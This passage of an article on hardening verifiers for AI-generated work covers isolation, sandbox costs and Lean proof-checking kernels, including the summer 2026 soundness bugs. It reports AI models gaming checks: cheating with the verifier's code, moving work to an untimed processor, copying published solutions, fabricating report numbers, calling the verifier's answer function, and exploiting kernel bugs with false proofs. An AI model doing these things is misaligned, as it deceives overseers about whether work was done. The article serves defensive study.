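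| Cheating without help | 70% → 30% → 12% | 93% → 3% → 0% | 90% → 63% → 35% |
| Cheating with a list of known methods | 95% → 18% → 5% | 68% → 4% → 0% | 99% → 39% → 16% |
| Cheating with the verifier's code | 99% → 96% → 63% | 98% → 93% → 81% | 99% → 95% → 74% |

Separation stopped most of the known methods but hardly affected attackers who could read the verifier's code. The search and repair rounds also helped against these attackers, but most of their attempts still succeeded. Operators should therefore keep the verifier's code private, but not rely on secrecy alone. The procedure can also stop before a task is robust. After five repairs to one GPU task, the procedure's attacker found no more exploits, but Opus 5 still cheated by moving the work to a processor that the timer did not measure.

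Without the three checks, repairs broke many tasks. Opus 5 failed all three honest attempts at 27 of the 102 Terminal Bench tasks, compared with 2 with the checks and 4 before any hardening. The checks slightly weakened the defence. Attacks with access to the verifier's code succeeded 63% of the time with them and 58% without. The checks also missed some damage on SETA, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on honest attempts fell from 92.5% to 84.5%.

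Hardening a task cost about $1.45 in model calls on Terminal Bench, $1.65 on SETA and $4.42 on KernelBench, excluding some of the judging and review. The operator pays this once per task, regardless of the number of candidates. A weaker model could already solve these tasks, so harder ones may cost more to repair and validate.

### Rules for the boundary

The verifier's files, tools and answers should be kept where the candidate can't reach them. The benchmark *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) used to include an instruction not to edit the tests. Its verifier now undoes any such edits before running the tests. The maintainers also removed the project history from each environment and cut off network access, because one model had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

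Where possible, the candidate should submit data instead of a program, because a verifier can read a table of results without running anything from the candidate's machine. If the output has to be a program, the verifier can run it under a restricted account that can't change the verifier's files, in a process that doesn't contain the expected answers. In some SETA tasks, submitted code called the verifier's own function for computing the answer. Proof checkers need similar isolation if a submitted file can run code during the check.

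The grader should accept candidate output only in a fixed, narrow format. Thaman's grader reads from a single folder, runs outside the candidate's environment and gives no credit for output that it can't parse. But a fixed format isn't enough on its own. One checker tested only whether a report contained three numbers and whether a model file existed, and an agent passed it with invented numbers and an empty file. Recomputing the results on hidden data exposed the fabrication.

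In Thaman's experiment, stricter boundaries of this kind cut the rate of shortcuts by 41.5%, and limiting file access cut it by 36.9%. Combined with randomised intermediate results and checks on each step, these two measures reduced shortcuts from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs. The share of tasks solved fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

Operators should also log every case where two verifiers disagree, along with the candidate, both verifiers' versions and the random seed. A person can then decide which verdict was right and turn the case into a new test. If the log contains only final scores, a successful attack looks the same as a correct answer.

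### What isolation costs per candidate

The time needed to start a fresh environment for every candidate depends mostly on what is already on the machine. Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Readie*, timed a container that needed three common Python packages. When the machine had to download everything, the container took 17.4 seconds to be ready, and fetching and unpacking the packages took 15 of those seconds. Restoring a memory snapshot (a saved copy of a running environment) with one of these packages already loaded took only 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. Restore time is roughly 0.32 seconds plus 0.3 seconds per 100 megabytes of snapshot.

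In the earlier example of 160 half-second checks per second, the stage keeps 80 workers busy. Adding 0.4 seconds per check to restore a snapshot raises this to 144 workers, and adding 17.4 seconds raises it to 2,864. The operator usually knows in advance which packages a task needs, and so can prepare one snapshot per task and restore it for each candidate. Every restored copy starts with the same memory, so the verifier has to draw its random inputs after the restore.

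Containers that start at the same time also compete for disks and processors. Yuan and colleagues measured 90 seconds of preparation with 128 containers starting in parallel, which was about a quarter of the time per attempt. Their lighter sandbox gives each candidate a private folder instead of a full container, which cut preparation to about 23 seconds. Both options share the host's operating system kernel, so a candidate that breaks out of either could reach other candidates' work. A virtual machine isolates candidates more strongly because it has its own kernel.

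That protection can be slow to start. In *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026), the slowest option, a cloud virtual machine, took up to 110 times as long to start as the fastest, a hosted sandbox. The gap shrank to 1.9 times when the task included copying a repository and running its tests. Graviet and colleagues work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes. Each extra second per candidate adds 278 hours of machine time per million candidates.

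Running the verifier separately requires a second environment for each candidate. If the candidate comes from an agent that works for several minutes, the system can start the verifier's container in the meantime, so the user doesn't wait any longer, although the container still uses machine time. Some starts will be far slower than average. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a training system for coding agents, reports that set-up and verification took little time on average but occasionally took very long. The system therefore sets a separate time limit for each stage, so that a slow start doesn't use up the time allowed for the candidate's tests.

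## What proof checkers guarantee and what they leave open

A test suite has to run the candidate program, so the program can interfere with the result. A formal proof can instead be passed to its verifier as plain data. The generator finds the proof, which is the hard part, and a small program called the *kernel* replays it and accepts it only if every step follows the rules of the logic. The kernel's verdict doesn't depend on how the generator found the proof.

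Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean, has nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines of code (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). One recent kernel checks all of it in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Writing formal proofs takes far longer. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people around 20 work-years. AI has made the writing much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines that its AI had written in 11 days.

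### What has to be trusted

People and models rarely write out every logical step of a proof. They write in a more convenient language and call *tactics*, programs that fill in the missing steps. Lean's elaborator turns the result into a *proof term*, which spells out the whole argument in Lean's basic logic, and the kernel checks this term. If a tactic makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the term, so the tactics and the elaborator don't have to be correct.

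A Lean file can also leave a gap in a proof with the keyword `sorry`, or add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. An added axiom could assume the theorem itself. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, and ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones.

These checks are enough for an honest author who might make mistakes. The Lean Language Reference treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it, and these programs can tamper with the checking or exploit a bug. For unreviewed AI-written proofs, the reference recommends a separate tool called Comparator.

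The *trusted computing base* is all the software and hardware that must be correct for a verdict to be believed. For Lean it includes:

- the kernel
- the compiler and runtime that turn the kernel's source code into a running program
- the operating system and the processor

A proof checker's soundness can also depend on its compiler and runtime. Lean no longer builds with old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in those versions can lead to unsound results in rare cases.

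The logic also has to be free of contradictions, since a contradiction would allow a proof of anything. Hales cites Werner, who showed in 1997 how to translate a close relative of Lean's logic into ordinary set theory with some additional axioms. A contradiction in that logic would therefore imply one in the set theory, which mathematicians have studied for much longer.

### How Comparator checks an untrusted proof

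The operator writes a *challenge* file that states the theorem and has `sorry` in place of the proof. The submitter provides a *solution* file with the same theorem and a real proof. The documentation in Reservoir's *Comparator* describes these steps:

1. Build the challenge in a sandbox, which limits the files that the build can change.
2. Export the result to a text format, again in a sandbox.
3. Build and export the solution in the same way.
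4. Check that everything the challenge's statement depends on is identical in the solution. This stops a submission from keeping the wording of the theorem while changing what one of its terms means.
5. Check that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
6. Replay the exported solution in the kernel from the beginning.

A solution that passes Comparator proves the same statement as the challenge, uses only permitted axioms and has been accepted by Lean's kernel. This guarantee holds only if the sandbox and the kernel work and the operator trusts the challenge file and everything it imports. The operator also must not have compiled the submission earlier on the same machine, because its code could have altered the challenge. Comparator can also run nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, after Lean's own, so that a false proof has to get past both.

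SafeVerify, the checker that Adamczewski used for the integer-sequence proofs, is simpler. According to Reservoir, it compares two compiled files, replays the definitions and proofs in them and allows only the three standard axioms. It doesn't replay imported files, so the operator has to trust those or check them separately. Comparator avoids loading compiled files because Lean maps them directly into memory, and someone could craft a file to attack the checker that way.

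Neither tool can correct a bad challenge file. A contributor in the Zulip Chat Archive warns that it is an easy mistake to have an AI write the file automatically, because Comparator treats the file as correct. An operator who lets the generator write both the statement and the proof learns only that it can prove some statement, which may not be the intended one.

Some tasks also ask the submitter to fill in a definition, such as the answer to whether a conjecture is true. A submission could give the conjecture itself as the answer and prove that the conjecture holds exactly when it holds. Comparator would accept this, so its documentation requires a person or another verifier to check every such answer. For yes-or-no questions, a fixed rule that accepts only "true" or "false" should be enough.

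### The kernel bugs of summer 2026

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug could make the kernel accept a proof of anything, but only if malicious code ran in the kernel's process. It did not affect Comparator, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

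The disproof was invalid. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains what happened in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Lean's kernel lacked a check on certain data types. Nanoda made that check, but the older version lacked an unrelated one, and the proof exploited both gaps. Nanoda's developers had already fixed the bug in nanoda. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report of that bug.

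On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later and released it the same day. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug could be exploited even through Comparator, so users who check untrusted proofs had to update both Lean and nanoda.

Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists the resulting fixes together with the two from July. Six of the entries are confirmed or possible soundness bugs, meaning that they might have let a false proof through:

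| Flaw | First fixed in | Affected Comparator with Lean's kernel alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared variables in one kind of definition (Hulin) | 4.32.1 | No |
| Missing check on certain data types (Collatz) | 4.32.2 | Yes |
| Possible further gap involving undeclared variables | 4.33.0 | No |
| Fault in the system that divides code into modules | 4.33.0 | No |
| Failure to recognise that some types could be propositions | 4.33.0 | Yes |
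| Clash with names that the kernel uses internally | 4.33.0 | No |

Comparator's isolation blocked four of the six vulnerabilities. The other two were still exploitable in an exported proof, where a sandbox doesn't help because the false proof is in the data that the kernel reads. Also running a current version of nanoda stopped both.

Selsam reported three more flaws, found with OpenAI's internal models, which Lean's developers fixed in September. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes how they differed:

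- One made the kernel's answer to a question depend on which questions it had answered earlier. Nanoda caught the two exploits that an OpenAI agent wrote for it.
- Another was in Lean's memory management and required at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. It did not affect kernels built without Lean's runtime.
- The last was a missing check that nanoda lacked too, so both kernels accepted the same false proof. The developers believe that a third kernel, lean4lean, did not have this flaw.

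The release notes do not describe how each of these affects Comparator. The flaw shared with nanoda could probably have let a false proof pass Comparator even with both kernels switched on, because nanoda reads the same kind of export.

All of these flaws required deliberately constructed input, and people looking for bugs found them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug without being asked. This is reassuring about proofs from current models, but less so about training, where rewarding one false proof can teach the generator to write more of them.

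### The dispute over independent kernels

De Moura concludes from the Collatz case that independent kernels work. The false proof needed two different bugs in two programs, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. Nanoda also caught every mistake Selsam had found by the time of the postmortem. Lean (2026) similarly argues in a set of slides that when two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

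In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, objects to independent checking because it requires storing complete proofs, which can take a great deal of memory. He compares this to towing a spare car everywhere, then finding that it doesn't work either when the first one breaks down. Other proof assistants avoid storing proofs by using a programming language that lets only the kernel create theorems, so anything marked as a theorem must have come from the kernel's rules.

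Paulson also thinks Lean's kernel does too much. It has built-in rules for complicated data types, and the Collatz bug was in those rules. Isabelle constructs such types outside the kernel from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in the construction can't create a contradiction. This took years of tedious work, but it leaves less code to trust.

Paulson wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that the main kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura published the results from Selsam's search, which include such cases, though nobody had been relying on the false proofs. Paulson's argument about the size of the kernel still holds, and Lean's developers seem to agree with part of it, since they are now simplifying the kernel's logic and working on smaller kernels.

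The benefit of a second kernel depends on how independently it was written. Lean4lean had the same Collatz bug as the official kernel because its developer had copied the design of that part. As with stacked learned verifiers, checks that share mistakes add less protection than the same number of independent checks.

Some people proposed restricting the programs that a Lean file can run, since the Collatz proof needed one to reach the faulty part of the kernel. De Moura rejects this because an attacker can also write a compiled file directly or change the computer's memory, so the kernel itself has to reject bad input from any source.

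### Kernels with a proof of their own

A more thorough remedy is to prove that the checker never accepts a false proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, first tried to build a checker that justified each of its steps in a simpler logic as it ran. That checker could handle a large part of Mathlib but took too much extra computation. The next attempt, *con-leche*, has one proof that covers the whole program, so checking a particular theorem needs no extra computation.

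Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's supervision. De Moura reports that con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking Mathlib, so the stronger guarantee doesn't make checking slower.

The guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent. It also depends on the official Lean kernel, which checked the proof and could in principle have a bug that hid a mistake. Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, which nobody has fully verified. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation, *con-ron*, follows the same checking method. A fault in Lean's runtime is unlikely to appear in Rust's as well, so running both checkers protects against most such faults.

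Since version 4.35.0, released in October, Lean has come with the proof checkers nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. One command runs all four, along with the official kernel and a version of that kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted. The ordinary kernel might return a wrong answer in that case.

### Whether the statement is the right one

A perfect kernel would still only show that the formal statement has a proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains how to read the claim that a proof "is checked in Lean" in a post on the blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises the four questions that readers should ask:

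1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in the kernel?

Software can answer the second and third questions, and several kernels together give a good answer to the fourth. The first needs someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean. Buzzard gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example:

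`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

The Lean statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3 compiles without an error, but it is false. Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

A sound kernel would never accept a proof of a false statement, so a successful proof is some evidence that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Buzzard considers this the strongest evidence for the classification of finite simple groups, a recent result that the company Axiom announced with a formal proof. But a proof does not rule out a statement that is too easy. If someone accidentally added the condition that n is both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would be true and trivial to prove, because no number meets the condition.

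Reading the statement can take a lot of work when the library lacks the necessary definitions. Axiom's file imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of which about 5,600 contain definitions that determine what the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. Checking these definitions still requires much less reading than checking a proof of millions of lines, and reviewers have to do it only once for each statement, however many candidate proofs the generator submits.

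The formal theorem can also be correct but weaker than the paper's main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, around 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard counts about 38 theorems, out of 290 with Lean code, where the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not said that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an open problem in algebra since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary that covers less. The kernel checks such a file correctly, but a reader who sees only "checked in Lean" may think the check covers the main result. Formal checking is still valuable here, since a sign error led to the retraction of three papers from the same release, none of which had Lean code.

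### When the written proof and the formal proof differ

Even if it proves the right statement, a formal proof may not confirm the argument in the accompanying paper. OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up, and published a Lean version with it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) disputes how far Lean supports this result, arguing that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one.

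An AI translating a proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so if a step in the original is wrong or unclear, the AI can replace it with a different step that works. The theorem then has a valid proof in Lean, but the original proof may still contain the mistake.

The objection therefore concerns the paper's argument, not the theorem's truth. A different proof is just as good for a pipeline that only needs a true theorem. But if a person wants to learn from the written argument or reuse its steps elsewhere, someone has to compare the two proofs.

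Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. No algorithm can decide this for every program, so none can translate every mathematical text faithfully. An expert can still judge whether one short Lean statement is right, just as programmers can often tell that a particular program will stop.

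### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. This 1859 conjecture concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no paper for people to read. A written version would have run to more than 250,000 pages.

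The statement of the Riemann Hypothesis was easy to check, because Mathlib already contained it in a few lines and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it before the proof appeared. It says that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the day after it appeared, using Buzzard's four questions. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files was the one in Mathlib, and several kernels, including the official one, accepted the exported proof. The kernels read the export as data, so malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

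Andrew Sutherland of MIT recorded how long the individual checks took in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026):

| Kernel | Time | Processor threads | Thread-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoda | 27 min 42 s | 80 | 37 |
| con-leche | 3 min 15 s | 64 | 3.5 |

The thread-hours are the time multiplied by the number of threads, so they overstate the work if some threads were idle. Both figures are tiny compared with Alpöge's months of work with Claude. The official kernel checks an exported proof on only one thread and was still running when Sutherland published these times on the evening of the release.

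Checking at this scale still needs a large machine. The exported proof is 61.6 gigabytes, and running Comparator on it needs about 100 gigabytes of memory. Compiling the source files first can be harder than checking the export. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

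Several checks also ended without a verdict at first. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not check the proof because they did not support one of its data types, so Sutherland used a newer version of con-leche. Lean4lean reached its limit on computing steps in five of the 175,187 files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. They also wrote a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. Both prove exactly the same statements as the original, so nobody had to work out the meaning of the theorems again.

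In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reports checking both the original proof and the 76,000-line version. Six kernels accepted the shorter proof in a single five-hour run of Comparator. The run included single-threaded kernels, so its time can't be compared directly with the times for nanoda or con-leche on the original. Rubinstein's cluster did not allow Comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland got the same result with the sandbox on.

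The number of lines in a proof is only a rough guide to how much computation it takes to check. A single line can require an enormous calculation, so Lean now limits each number the kernel computes to 128 megabytes. Very long proofs are also a problem. De Moura mentions one project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the current method of exporting everything to external kernels won't work at that size. Lean's developers are working on a more compact export format and on incremental checking, which would skip unchanged parts.

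Mathematicians also want to know why the theorem is true, and a kernel's check doesn't show that. Rubinstein has started writing a guide to the argument with several AI systems. Its second draft has 265 pages and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements, each of which still needs a written proof.
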